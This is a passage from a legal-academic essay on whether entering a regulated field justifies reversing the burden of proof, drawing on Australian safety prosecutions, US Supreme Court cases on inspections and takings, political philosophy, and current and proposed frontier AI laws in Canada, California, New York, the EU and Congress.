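The injury rates cover a period almost entirely before the change. Compared with Victoria, injuries fell faster in New South Wales but more slowly in Queensland. South Australia, which had no reverse onus, had the largest fall of the four, at 39.9%. Injuries did not jump after the change. Preliminary rates for 2012–13, which use a slightly different definition, were lower than the year before in all three states. Safety Solutions, a trade publication, reports a further national fall of 10% between 2013–14 and 2016–17.

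Injury rates are a poor test, though, because they depend on a state's mix of jobs and its compensation rules, and they were falling almost everywhere.

Convictions are a more relevant measure. In the three full years before the model law, Victoria had 317 successful cases and New South Wales had 261, even though Victoria has fewer workers and its prosecutors had more to prove. New South Wales also counted each convicted defendant separately, which if anything raised its total.

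Success rates are harder to compare, because New South Wales and Victoria reported only their successes. Queensland succeeded in 81% of the cases it finished in 2010–11 and 80% in each of the next two years. But some of the later cases would have begun under the old law, and the new law allowed agreements that also counted as successes.

There is little evidence on how often prosecutions succeeded in New South Wales under the reverse onus. A speaker quoted by International Coal News recalled "an almost 100% strike rate" under it. *Trends in Prosecutions* gives an average conviction rate of 76% for the thirteen years to 1987–88, but that period began well before the 1983 Act.

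Prosecutions under the model law have had very high success rates in recent years. DWF's *Queensland workplaces warned by Safety Prosecutors first Annual Report* (2019) says the state's safety prosecutor reported a rate of 100% in its first annual report, though only fourteen cases had finished and one ended in an agreement. Across Australia, Safe Work Australia counted 308 prosecutions in 2025, of which 99% led to a financial penalty.

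The burden of proof can affect outcomes even when the conviction rate is high, because prosecutors choose their cases. When they have more to prove, they can drop weaker cases and still win the rest. The Queensland prosecutor's office withdrew eight files before charging anyone because it saw no reasonable prospect of success. Some of the firms involved may have been careless and might have been convicted under a reverse onus. Nobody counts the careless firms that avoid conviction this way, or the careful firms that were convicted under the old rule.

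The model law also changed several things at once, including the penalties, so it would be hard to attribute a rise or fall in convictions to the burden alone. A reverse onus changes the outcome only in cases where the proof falls between "probable" and "sure". If those are five in a hundred, Queensland would have about five a year. An effect that small would be hard to detect, because the number of cases Queensland finished fell by 37 between 2008–09 and 2009–10 with no change in the burden.

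The figures cannot rule out a small effect on enforcement, but they are evidence against the collapse that Webb predicted for Canada. Australian prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a precaution was practicable, and they still win hundreds of cases a year.

### The same choice without the burden

In 2008, a haulage company might have had one depot in Albury, on the New South Wales side of the Murray River, and another in Wodonga, on the Victorian side. It would have chosen the same trade, known the same dangers and made the same kind of profit in both towns. But if a forklift injured someone in Albury, the company had to prove that a further precaution was impracticable, while in Wodonga the prosecution had to prove that it was practicable. Four years later, the prosecution had the burden of proof in Albury too, although the company had made no new choice.

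The duties were worded differently, and the speaker in *International Coal News* described the new standard as a lesser one. But the High Court held in *Kirk* that the old defences set the limits of the old duty. Both statutes required only reasonably practicable precautions, so a manager could have used the same safety plan at both depots.

The company accepted a duty of care in both towns, but this did not settle who had to prove a breach. Step 5 of the licensing rationale therefore does not follow from step 4.

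A defender of the rationale can fairly reply that a company's choice to enter the field only permits a legislature to impose the burden, and that Victoria chose not to. Nothing in the Australian reform shows that the old rule was unjust. But on this view the company accepts whatever burden the law contains, including the opposite one after a reform, so its choice gives a legislature no reason to prefer either rule. The reason has to come from elsewhere, and in Australia both sides argued from knowledge, penalties and the needs of enforcement.

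British courts can still justify the reverse burden by pointing, as the court did in *Davies*, to complex cases in which only the defendant has the expertise. The Australian figures provide little test of this claim. Construction accounted for 43% of the defendants in 2025, manufacturing for 20% and mining for 6%. A typical case involved a kind of machinery that inspectors know well. According to SafeWork NSW, the state regulator, a court fined Pacific Tissue A$150,000 after a machine drew a 19-year-old operator's hand into its rollers.

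The reasoning in *Chugg* depends on inspectors' experience with other firms. An inspector can know more than the employer about a hazard because other firms have the same hazard and have tried different ways of removing it. If only one company runs a process, inspectors have no other firms to learn from. They can still demand its documents and question its staff, but the prosecution would need an expert to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a further precaution was practicable, and every qualified expert might work for the defendant.

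The British argument works well for such a company, though it does not depend on the company's choice to enter a regulated activity. It supports a much narrower rule than section 40, which also covers cases like that of the reversing digger.

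## Gun dealers, pesticide makers and raisin growers: what entry can be taken to accept

Cory wrote that regulated defendants accept certain "terms and conditions" of entry, and Tuckey wrote that Davies must be taken to have accepted the controls on his trade. Neither explained how to tell which terms a business accepts by entering a market. The US Supreme Court has addressed that question in more detail, in cases about whether a gun dealer must admit an inspector without a warrant and whether a raisin grower must give the government part of the crop.

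These cases concern searches and property. None decided who must prove that a defendant took care, so they cannot show that entering an industry means accepting a reversed burden of proof. But they do show when American judges have treated entry as accepting other kinds of burden, and when they have refused to.

### Inspection without a warrant

A policeman and a US Treasury agent visited a pawnshop whose operator held a federal licence to sell sporting guns. The agent checked the books and asked to see a locked storeroom. When the dealer asked whether he had a warrant, the agent had none but gave him a copy of the section of the Gun Control Act of 1968 that authorised such inspections. "Well, that's what it says so I guess it's okay," the dealer replied, and unlocked the door. The agent found two sawed-off rifles that the licence did not cover, and a court convicted the dealer of trading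 in such weapons without paying the special tax on them.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, which usually means that officials need a warrant. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed a warrantless search of a gun dealer's premises. Justice Byron White wrote that a dealer who "chooses to engage in this pervasively regulated business" and accepts a federal licence knows that officials will inspect his records and guns. Each year the government sent every licensee an updated account of his duties and the inspector's powers.

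White wrote that the legality of the search depended "not on consent but on the authority of a valid statute". The dealer's choice of trade mattered because it reduced the privacy he could expect. White also relied on the fact that tracing guns helps to prevent violent crime, that Congress had confined the inspections to business hours, and that a dealer who knew an inspector was coming could hide the evidence. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, thought that consent should have mattered and that the dealer had not given it, because a man who steps aside for an official claiming legal authority has not agreed freely.

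White returned to the subject in a case about an ordinary employer. In September 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector walked into Barlow's, Inc., an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, and asked to see the employees' work area. The firm had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked for a warrant and turned the inspector away when he had none.

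In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with Barlow by five votes to three. Justice White accepted that someone who goes into liquor or guns "has voluntarily chosen to subject himself to a full arsenal of governmental regulation", because those trades had a long tradition of close supervision that anyone entering them must know about. The government argued that every business in interstate commerce had such a tradition. White replied that simply running one could amount to consent only in "the most fictional sense".

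This is a problem for the reasoning in *Davies*, because the American law covered employers in general, much as Britain's 1974 Act does. Tuckey treated an ordinary employer as someone who had chosen to operate in a regulated field, while White thought such an employer had made no such choice. However, the American Act was only five years old when the inspector visited Barlow, whereas Britain had had factory inspectors since 1833.

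Barlow's victory was also limited. The inspector could return with a warrant, which he could get without suspecting a violation, as long as he showed that the agency had chosen the firm by reasonable standards. Barlow also still had to obey every safety rule. In the Supreme Court's view, an employer took on safety duties by employing people but did not give up the right to insist on a warrant.

In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about stone quarries, the Supreme Court said the test ultimately depended on how pervasive and regular the regulation was. Relying only on the length of regulation would produce absurd results, it said, because new industries would escape. Its example was nuclear power, which was young and could be enormously dangerous.

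That test is partly circular. A legislature could regulate a trade heavily and then point to the regulation as proof that traders had accepted more of it. The Court reduced this problem in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) by asking whether the trade was dangerous in itself. Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details and show them to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court voted five to four to strike down the inspection rule because it gave operators no chance to have a neutral party review a demand before they faced a penalty.

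Justice Sonia Sotomayor counted only four industries that the Court had treated as closely regulated in 45 years: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards, which are a major market for stolen cars and parts. She did not add hotels, because "nothing inherent in the operation of hotels poses a clear and significant risk". Their licences did not set them apart, since every business in Los Angeles had one. Little's *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* describes the ruling as a significant restriction of the earlier doctrine.

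Lower courts still disagree about the limits. In 2024 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a Kansas dog trainer's challenge to warrantless inspections and told the trial court to decide whether his business was closely regulated. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, it also revived his claim that the state had unlawfully made his licence depend on giving up Fourth Amendment rights. So even an actual licence with conditions may not settle what its holder has accepted.

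The kind of burden matters too. The Manhattan Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson*, a brief about a Maine rule on commercial lobstering, argues that the precedents allow inspections of a closely regulated trade but not surveillance. If that is right, accepting one form of control does not mean accepting a more intrusive form that serves the same purpose. A factory owner could similarly say that he accepted inspections and record-keeping under safety law, but not a conviction whenever the evidence leaves a jury unsure.

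### Pesticide data and raisins

Pesticide makers must register a product with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it in the United States, and support the application with test data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on this data and treated much of it as trade secrets. In 1978 Congress allowed the EPA to disclose health, safety and environmental data to the public. It also allowed the agency to use one company's data to assess a rival's application, in some cases only after ten years. Monsanto sued under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use.

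The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984) that the government had not taken the data Monsanto submitted after the change. Monsanto knew the conditions, which were rationally related to a legitimate government interest, and chose to submit its data "in exchange for the economic advantages of a registration".

The Court treated older data differently. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential, and Monsanto submitted data on that understanding. The EPA might therefore owe Monsanto compensation if it broke that guarantee. Before 1972 the law didn't say whether the data would be kept secret or disclosed. Monsanto still lost on the data from that period, because pesticides had long been a matter of public concern and the company should have realised that the government might one day decide to publish it. Anyone who enters a hazardous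 field may therefore have to expect future rules, though not rules that contradict what the government has promised.

In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to extend this reasoning to raisins. A federal programme to stabilise the raisin market required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, free of charge. The share was 47% in 2002–03 and 30% the next year. Marvin and Laura Horne refused to let in the trucks the government sent to collect their raisins. The government fined them about $480,000, the value of the missing raisins, and added a penalty of just over $200,000.

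The government argued that growers had chosen the raisin market and could leave it by planting other crops or selling their grapes for juice or wine. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that "Let them sell wine" was probably not much comfort to the growers. He relied on an earlier case, in which New York had required landlords to allow cable television equipment on their buildings. The Court had rejected the argument that owners could avoid the requirement by ceasing to be landlords, because the same reasoning would let the government take over some of their apartments as offices.

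The government could not rely on *Monsanto*, because a permit to sell dangerous chemicals is a valuable benefit, whereas selling produce is an ordinary use of one's own property. "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack," Roberts wrote. Verdict's *Raisins, Regulations, and Politics in the Supreme Court* (2015) notes that all but one of his colleagues supported this part of the opinion.

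Wake, in *Check Your Rights at the Door* (2020), reads *Horne* to mean that the government may restrict what a business does but may not generally make it hand over particular assets as a condition of doing business. Wake worked for a small-business lobby's legal centre, but he too expects most regulation to survive.

### Hazard, notice and the link to the risk

| Case | What the government wanted | Special hazard | Notice | Link between the condition and the hazard | Did the government win? |
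|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Biswell* | To inspect guns and records without a warrant | Guns reaching criminals | Statute, licence and yearly list of duties | Inspections help to trace guns | Yes |
| *Barlow's* | To inspect almost any workplace without a warrant | Varies from firm to firm | Statute | Inspections find unsafe conditions | No |
| *Patel* | To see hotel registers on demand | None | City ordinance | Records may deter criminals from using hotels | No |
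| *Monsanto*, data from after the 1978 change | To disclose test data and use them for rivals' applications | Toxic chemicals | Statute and registration process | The data describe the hazard | Yes |
| *Horne* | To receive 47% or 30% of the crop | None | Federal marketing order | None | No |

All five businesses could have known about the rule they challenged, but the government won only where the trade was unusually dangerous and the condition dealt directly with that danger. Notice alone was therefore not enough to count as acceptance. Five cases about two different rights cannot establish a general rule. But the choice to enter a trade explains surprisingly little about who won, since the Hornes chose raisins as freely as Monsanto chose pesticides.

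The Court has since put more weight on the link. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), it held that California could not make farms admit union organisers without compensating them for the access. It added that a government may require access as a condition of certain benefits if the condition has an "essential nexus" with its purpose and is roughly proportionate to it, and that health and safety inspections will therefore generally be lawful. *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery* argues that union access did meet this test, because it was part of California's effort to end violence in the fields and led to agreements that protected farmworkers from pesticides.

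A reversed burden of proof would pass part of such a test. If a chemical company has to bring evidence of its care to court, the public learns something about the hazard, as it did from Monsanto's data. But an evidential burden would be enough for that, and the public would learn nothing more about the hazard from the extra convictions under a legal burden. Whether those convictions are proportionate to the hazard depends partly on how many careless companies would otherwise escape conviction, which nobody showed in *Wholesale Travel*.

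*Horne* also bears on one of Dickson's and Bingham's arguments for reversed burdens, that the legislature could have allowed no defence at all. The Hornes conceded that the government could ban the sale of raisins without automatically owing them compensation, and the government found it strange that they objected to something milder. Roberts replied that the Constitution is concerned with "means as well as ends". He was writing about property, but his reply also applies to the burden of proof, because a legislature's power to do something harsher does not make every milder measure fair.

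### Acceptance as consent

"Accepted" most literally means "agreed to". John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory, even just by travelling on the highway, tacitly agrees to obey its laws for as long as he does so. He can end the obligation by giving up his property there and leaving. In the same way, a company might agree to safety law by opening a factory and withdraw its agreement by closing it.

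David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by leaping into the ocean and dying, and who therefore doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying. Hume added that people can consent tacitly only to something they believe depends on their choice.

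The ship is a good comparison for the home carer who needs her car, a passable one for Davies, and a poor one for a chemical company, which could have put its money elsewhere. But the rules can also change after a company has started a project. The trial court in *Monsanto* found that a pesticide may take between 14 and 22 years to develop. A company that began work in 1965 might have been most of the way through when Congress changed the rules in 1978. It could still have stopped, but only by abandoning thirteen years of research. The Supreme Court took Monsanto's growing research budget as a sign that the company was willing to accept the new rules, but continuing a half-finished project is weaker evidence of willingness than starting a new one.

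Hume's point about belief is harder for a defender of reversed burdens to answer. No factory owner thinks section 40 depends on his agreement. If he wrote to the regulator to reject it, prosecutors would apply it to him anyway.

Consent could in principle justify a burden of proof as well as a duty of care, because people can agree to either. Defendants who plead guilty give up the presumption of innocence altogether, but they know the charge and enter the plea in open court. A company that opened a factory would be giving up part of the presumption for every future charge, without knowing what those charges would be. To really agree to that, it would at least need a clearly stated term before it entered and a reasonable alternative to entering. Whether a defendant had consented would therefore depend on when it entered, what the law was at the time, and what it would have lost by staying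 out.

If knowingly entering a market were enough to count as accepting its rules, the danger of the activity would not matter. The Hornes would have accepted the loss of their raisins, and the American judges could not have distinguished them from Monsanto.

### Acceptance as a fair return

Acceptance could instead mean owing something in return for a benefit. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set out this principle in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). When people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict their freedom, those who have obeyed the rules can demand the same from anyone who has benefited from their obedience, even if nobody promised anything. For example, when a careful manufacturer's rivals obey safety law, they cannot undercut it by leaving the guards off their machines. The manufacturer benefits from their obedience, so it owes them the same.

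Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people cannot create obligations for others just by giving them things. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and each take a day to play records and tell stories over it. One resident has enjoyed listening, but never asked for the system and would rather not give up a day to run it. Nozick thought the resident owed the neighbours nothing. He argued that for any obligation to arise, the benefit to each person would at least have to exceed their contribution.

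The government's case against the Hornes looks a lot like the neighbours' case against the listener. The appeals court had described an orderly raisin market as the benefit growers received in exchange for their raisins, but the Hornes had not asked for it. Growers could receive any profit left over when the government sold the reserve, but in one of the two years this was less than the crop had cost to produce, and in the other it was nothing.

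The Supreme Court distinguished an older case in which Maryland had made oyster packers hand over a tenth of their shells, or the equivalent in money. Maryland law treated the oysters as the state's property, so the packers were paying for something they had taken from the state. Monsanto and the gun dealer also differ from Nozick's listener, because each applied for permission to sell and profited from it.

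The idea that firms owe a fair return for the benefits of a well-regulated trade explains duties of care, licence fees, inspections and record-keeping well, since every firm contributes roughly its share. It explains a reversed burden of proof much less well. Suppose a thousand firms receive these benefits, and forty of them are careful but are convicted because they cannot prove it. Those forty bear fines and convictions that the other careful firms escape, although all of them received the same benefit.

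A defender could answer that every firm ran the same small risk and that the benefit to each outweighed it. That may be good enough for an insurance scheme, but people do not usually think it fair to distribute criminal convictions by chance, even when the odds are equal.

Under this account, a court should consider what the defendant gained, whether it sought the benefit, and how the burden compares with the gain. A rich company would owe more than Davies did. But even a very large profit would show only that the company can afford to contribute more to safety, not why it should contribute by losing a trial when the evidence is unclear.

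### Acceptance as responsibility for risk

A third possibility is that "accepted" is a loose way of saying that people must answer for the risks they impose on others. George Fletcher, a scholar of tort and criminal law, gave an influential account of such risks in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). Two pilots flying near each other create similar risks for each other, so one should have to compensate the other only if he was at fault. But a pilot whose plane crashes into a house has imposed a risk that the people inside did not impose on him. Fletcher called this a non-reciprocal risk and argued that the victims should be compensated even if the pilot was careful. Some writers now make a similar case for strict civil liability for AI developers.

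Fletcher's distinction fits the American cases better than consent does. Gun dealers and pesticide makers expose the public to dangers that the public does not create for them, while raisin growers expose the public to little danger. The distinction may also help explain why British prosecutors must prove careless driving but need not prove that an employer could have done more. Drivers endanger each other about equally, whereas a factory owner endangers a press operator far more than the operator endangers the owner. Pedestrians and cyclists weaken this explanation somewhat, because they face far more danger from drivers than they create.

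But Fletcher was explaining who should pay for an injury. The pilot pays whether or not he was careful, so nobody has to prove whether he was. Compensation also moves a loss from the victim to the person who created the risk, without implying that he did wrong. It is hard to extend this idea to make a firm that creates a danger also bear the risk of a court's mistake, because a fine wrongly imposed on a careful firm goes to the state and does nothing for the injured worker.

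The philosopher Antony Duff comes closer to justifying reversing the burden of proof. In *Answering for Crime* (2007), he distinguishes responsibility, or having to answer for something, from liability, or deserving blame or punishment for it. A defendant who is responsible for creating a danger can still avoid liability by giving a good answer. Duff also argues that people who engage in dangerous activities can owe others both safety and assurance that they are acting safely.

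Suppose a company stores chlorine next to a school. The parents need the tanks to be sound, and because they cannot inspect them, they also need a good reason to believe that they are. Chlorine then leaks, and after hearing all the company's evidence, a jury still thinks it 60% likely that the company could reasonably have done more. If the company never had any other evidence, it could not have given the parents a good reason to believe the tanks were sound before the leak either. It failed them in this respect even if its engineers had done everything they should.

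This gives step 5 a reason that consent and fair return do not provide. It also supports a heavier burden than an evidential one. A company can meet an evidential burden with testimony that leaves a 40% chance that it was careful, which would not reassure any parent. A firm can owe the parents evidence of its care even when it was careful, so the argument does not assume that a firm without good records was probably careless.

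The argument still has a gap, because the parents need assurance while the tanks are full, but a trial may take place years later. By then, a company that gave them good evidence may have lost it, and could be convicted under a reversed burden anyway. Moreover, section 40 applies to the offence of failing to do what was reasonably practicable, whereas a careful company that kept poor records has failed at record-keeping.

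If acceptance means responsibility for risk, a court should ask how serious the danger is, who faces it, whether those people impose a similar risk in return, and whether they can check for themselves that the activity is safe. The defendant's profit and licence matter little. Choice matters only because a person forced to create a danger has an excuse. Fletcher discussed a New York taxi driver who jumped from his moving cab to escape an armed robber. The cab ran on and hit a mother and her children, but the threat excused the driver.

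Assurance is also most useful before anything goes wrong. A regulator could refuse to let the company fill its tanks until it had shown that they were safe. The company would then bear the burden of proof for the reason Duff gives, but if it failed to meet that burden, it would have to leave the tanks empty and nobody would be convicted of a crime.

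## Is frontier AI a regulated field?

Step 2 of the licensing rationale is that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the activity was hazardous and regulated. The chlorine company, for example, could have looked up the rules on storage tanks before it bought one. But Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic started in 2010, 2015 and 2021, when no law in force dealt specifically with the models they went on to build. Legislators have since passed several laws and proposed many more. One of the earliest bills, in Canada, contained a reverse onus.

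### Canada's lapsed bill

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27. AIDA classed designing or developing an AI system in the course of interprovincial or international trade as a "regulated activity", the same term Cory used. Breaking its main duties would have been an offence, but section 30(4) would have given a defence to those who "establish that they exercised due diligence" (text in Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023, *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*).

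In Canadian law, "establish" normally imposes a legal burden of proof. The Competition Act provision that the Supreme Court upheld in *Wholesale Travel* used the words "if he establishes that". Under AIDA, the prosecution would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a company had, for example, released a system without testing its safeguards. The company would then have been guilty unless it proved, on a balance of probabilities, that it had taken all reasonable care. Proof that an employee had committed the offence would have been enough to convict the company, unless the company established that the employee had acted without its knowledge or consent.

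The maximum fine for a company was C$10 million or 3% of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater. Courts could have fined individuals for these offences but not imprisoned them. The bill allowed prison only for separate offences that required a guilty mind, such as releasing a system while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about this, if the harm then occurred. The due diligence defence did not apply to those offences. AIDA therefore followed the critics of *Wholesale Travel* quite closely. It reversed the burden only where the penalty was a fine, as Lamer had suggested, and required a guilty mind for prison, as Libman proposes.

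The 2022 text of the bill put most duties on people responsible for "high-impact" systems and left the definition of that term to later regulations, so a company training a large language model that year could not tell from the bill whether it would have to comply. In November 2023, Canada's Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) sent a parliamentary committee amendments that covered general-purpose systems by name.

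Under the amendments, a company releasing such a system for the first time would have had to assess the harm that foreseeable uses could cause, take measures against it and test whether they worked. A qualified third party would have checked the company's compliance. The company would also have had to keep records demonstrating most of this so, like Lord Nicholls's trader with his invoices, a careful developer would have had much of its defence on file before any charge.

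The amendments set no threshold of computing power or revenue. A ten-person start-up would have had the same basic duties as OpenAI, although the official enforcing them would have had to consider the size of the business. Nobody would have needed permission to release a system, but the minister could have ordered a company to withdraw one that seemed to pose a serious risk of imminent harm.

AIDA lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended. Canada has since concentrated on chatbots. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*). In September the AI minister, Evan Solomon, was still promising a technology regulator (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*). The government is also promoting a "global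 technology stability board" (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*).

A duty to act responsibly satisfies step 4 of the licensing rationale but does not settle step 5. But if a Canadian statute makes breaching such a duty a regulatory offence and does not specify the burden of proof, the defendant must prove due diligence under *Sault Ste. Marie*. An AI developer in Canada should therefore expect a reversed burden unless Parliament provides otherwise, which is better notice than most developers elsewhere have had.

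### The laws in force

Legislators in the United States have mostly required developers to disclose their safety practices. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large AI companies to report safety standards and catastrophic risks, according to Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Regulating the Frontier* treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

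The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can comply.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a developer in | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same thresholds, after amendments that brought it close to SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, which creates a presumption of "systemic risk"; no revenue threshold |
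| What it must do | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours and file a statement with a new state office | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure it against theft, report serious incidents |
| Does it need permission to release a model? | No | No | No, but it must notify the European Commission |
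| Who proves what in enforcement | The attorney general must prove a breach in a civil case | The attorney general must prove a breach in a civil case | The Commission must find an intentional or negligent breach before it fines; the developer must rebut the presumption of systemic risk |

These thresholds are hard to cross by accident. A hundred thousand AI chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about a month to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A company that books that much hardware for a month has time to ask a lawyer which rules apply. It is in a much better position than Barlow, the Idaho electrician, who came under American safety law just by employing people.

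None of the three laws makes it a crime to develop AI carelessly. California and New York use civil penalties, which make a reverse onus almost unnecessary there. Suppose New York's attorney general sues a developer for breaking its own safety framework, and the court thinks it 60% likely that it did. The developer loses, because the attorney general only has to prove that a breach is more likely than not. The developer would also lose if it bore the burden of proof. Who bears the burden changes the result only when the evidence is evenly balanced or missing. Legislators who choose civil penalties therefore get most of the effect of a reverse onus in criminal law, without having to argue that developers accepted that burden by entering the field.

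SB 53 reverses the burden of proof in one place, for whistleblower claims. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger probably contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This standard is higher than section 40's, but the employee must first prove that link, and the developer does not risk a criminal conviction. The reversal is not based on the choice to build AI, since it relies on the employer's knowledge of its own motives and the same rule protects whistleblowers in ordinary Californian businesses.

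The EU's rules come closer to reversing the burden of proof on safety. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ operations may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but must support the argument with evidence. A developer that does not follow the code of practice or an official standard must show that it complies with the rules in some other way. This resembles the British rule for a factory that departs from an approved code. Developers that sign the code promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining that judgment.

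Under SB 53, a developer can also incur a penalty for breaking commitments it wrote itself. It has accepted those commitments far more literally than Davies accepted any obligation. But because the developer decides how demanding they are, a cautious lawyer will advise it to promise little. Promising to run certain tests also doesn't commit it to proving at a criminal trial that the tests were enough.

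Some developers may already be subject to section 40. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London. If the way it ran its business there put people in physical danger, prosecutors could in principle charge it under the same Act as Davies, and section 40 would then apply. Such a prosecution would be novel, and the Act would not cover harms such as data theft. Still, a British AI company cannot claim it had no notice that employers may face a reversed burden.

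### Proposals to block or license models

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), it would have required developers to put reasonable safeguards in place before releasing a model, subject to outside audits, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

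Members of Congress have returned to the idea of blocking dangerous models. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors on 23 July 2026. The bill grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft would have applied to frontier developers with revenue above $50 million, a tenth of the state laws' threshold for large developers, and its definition of catastrophic risk did not require the harm to come from a single incident, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out.

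The July version of FRONTIER sorted developers into tiers by computing power, revenue and spending on AI. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the bill also had provisions for suspending a model's development or deployment, and for overriding new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

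*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. FRONTIER now sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months.

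SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If that liability applied even to careful developers, nobody would have to prove whether a developer had been careful. The same is true of Fletcher's pilot, who pays for the house he crashed into whether or not he was careful.

The companies have made proposals of their own. In October 2026, *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. The next month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a considerably tougher plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators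 inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI firms as well as a power to block releases. If Congress created such a duty, it would face the question of who should bear the burden of proof, which New South Wales and Victoria answered differently.

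### Approval and conviction

A company that applies for a licence under MONITOR would have to show that its model is safe enough. People often call this putting the burden of proof on developers. It does, but the consequence of failing to meet the burden is different from that in *Davies*, because the company would be barred from releasing its model, whereas Davies faced conviction.

The two burdens also concern different facts. A regulator deciding on a release wants to know how the model is likely to behave, while a criminal court applying a due diligence defence wants to know what the company did. A model can turn out to be safe or dangerous whether or not the company was careful.

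A mistaken refusal also has different consequences from a mistaken conviction. Suppose a hundred models await approval, and the evidence for each suggests a 60% chance that it is acceptably safe. If developers only have to show that a model is probably safe, the regulator approves all hundred, including about forty that are not. If they have to show a 95% chance, it refuses all hundred, including about sixty that are safe. The developers of those sixty lose revenue, and the public loses useful services for a while, but nobody is convicted of an offence. A refused developer can run more tests and apply again, whereas a convicted one cannot go back and keep better records. The example shows that putting the burden on developers does little for safety unless the standard is high.

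American food and drug law requires a company to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but leaves the legal burden of proof on the government in a criminal prosecution. In *United States v. Park* (1975), prosecutors charged the president of a supermarket chain under the same statute after rats got into food at one of its warehouses. The US Supreme Court held that an executive could be guilty without taking part in the violation or knowing about it. If he claimed that he had been powerless to prevent it, he only had to produce evidence, and the government still had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. The Court did not infer that people in the industry had agreed to prove their innocence, even though the industry is dangerous, heavily regulated and entered by choice.

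Under an approval system, however, it would be more accurate to say that developers had accepted their obligations. A developer with a MONITOR licence would have a list of terms, which Jull's builder never receives, and would be in roughly the same position as Fitzpatrick with his fishing licence. Congress could even add a licence term requiring the holder to prove its diligence in any later prosecution. The developer would then have full notice of that burden, but someone would still have to explain why the term was fair.

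That explanation would be harder to give than under section 40. A regulator that has approved a model already holds the developer's test results and its case for releasing it, and under SAFE or Amodei's plan its evaluators would have worked inside the company. As they see more, it becomes harder to argue that only the developer knows what happened. The Australian reviewers' point about investigative powers implies that giving evaluators access to everything weakens a legislature's case for reversing the burden at trial.

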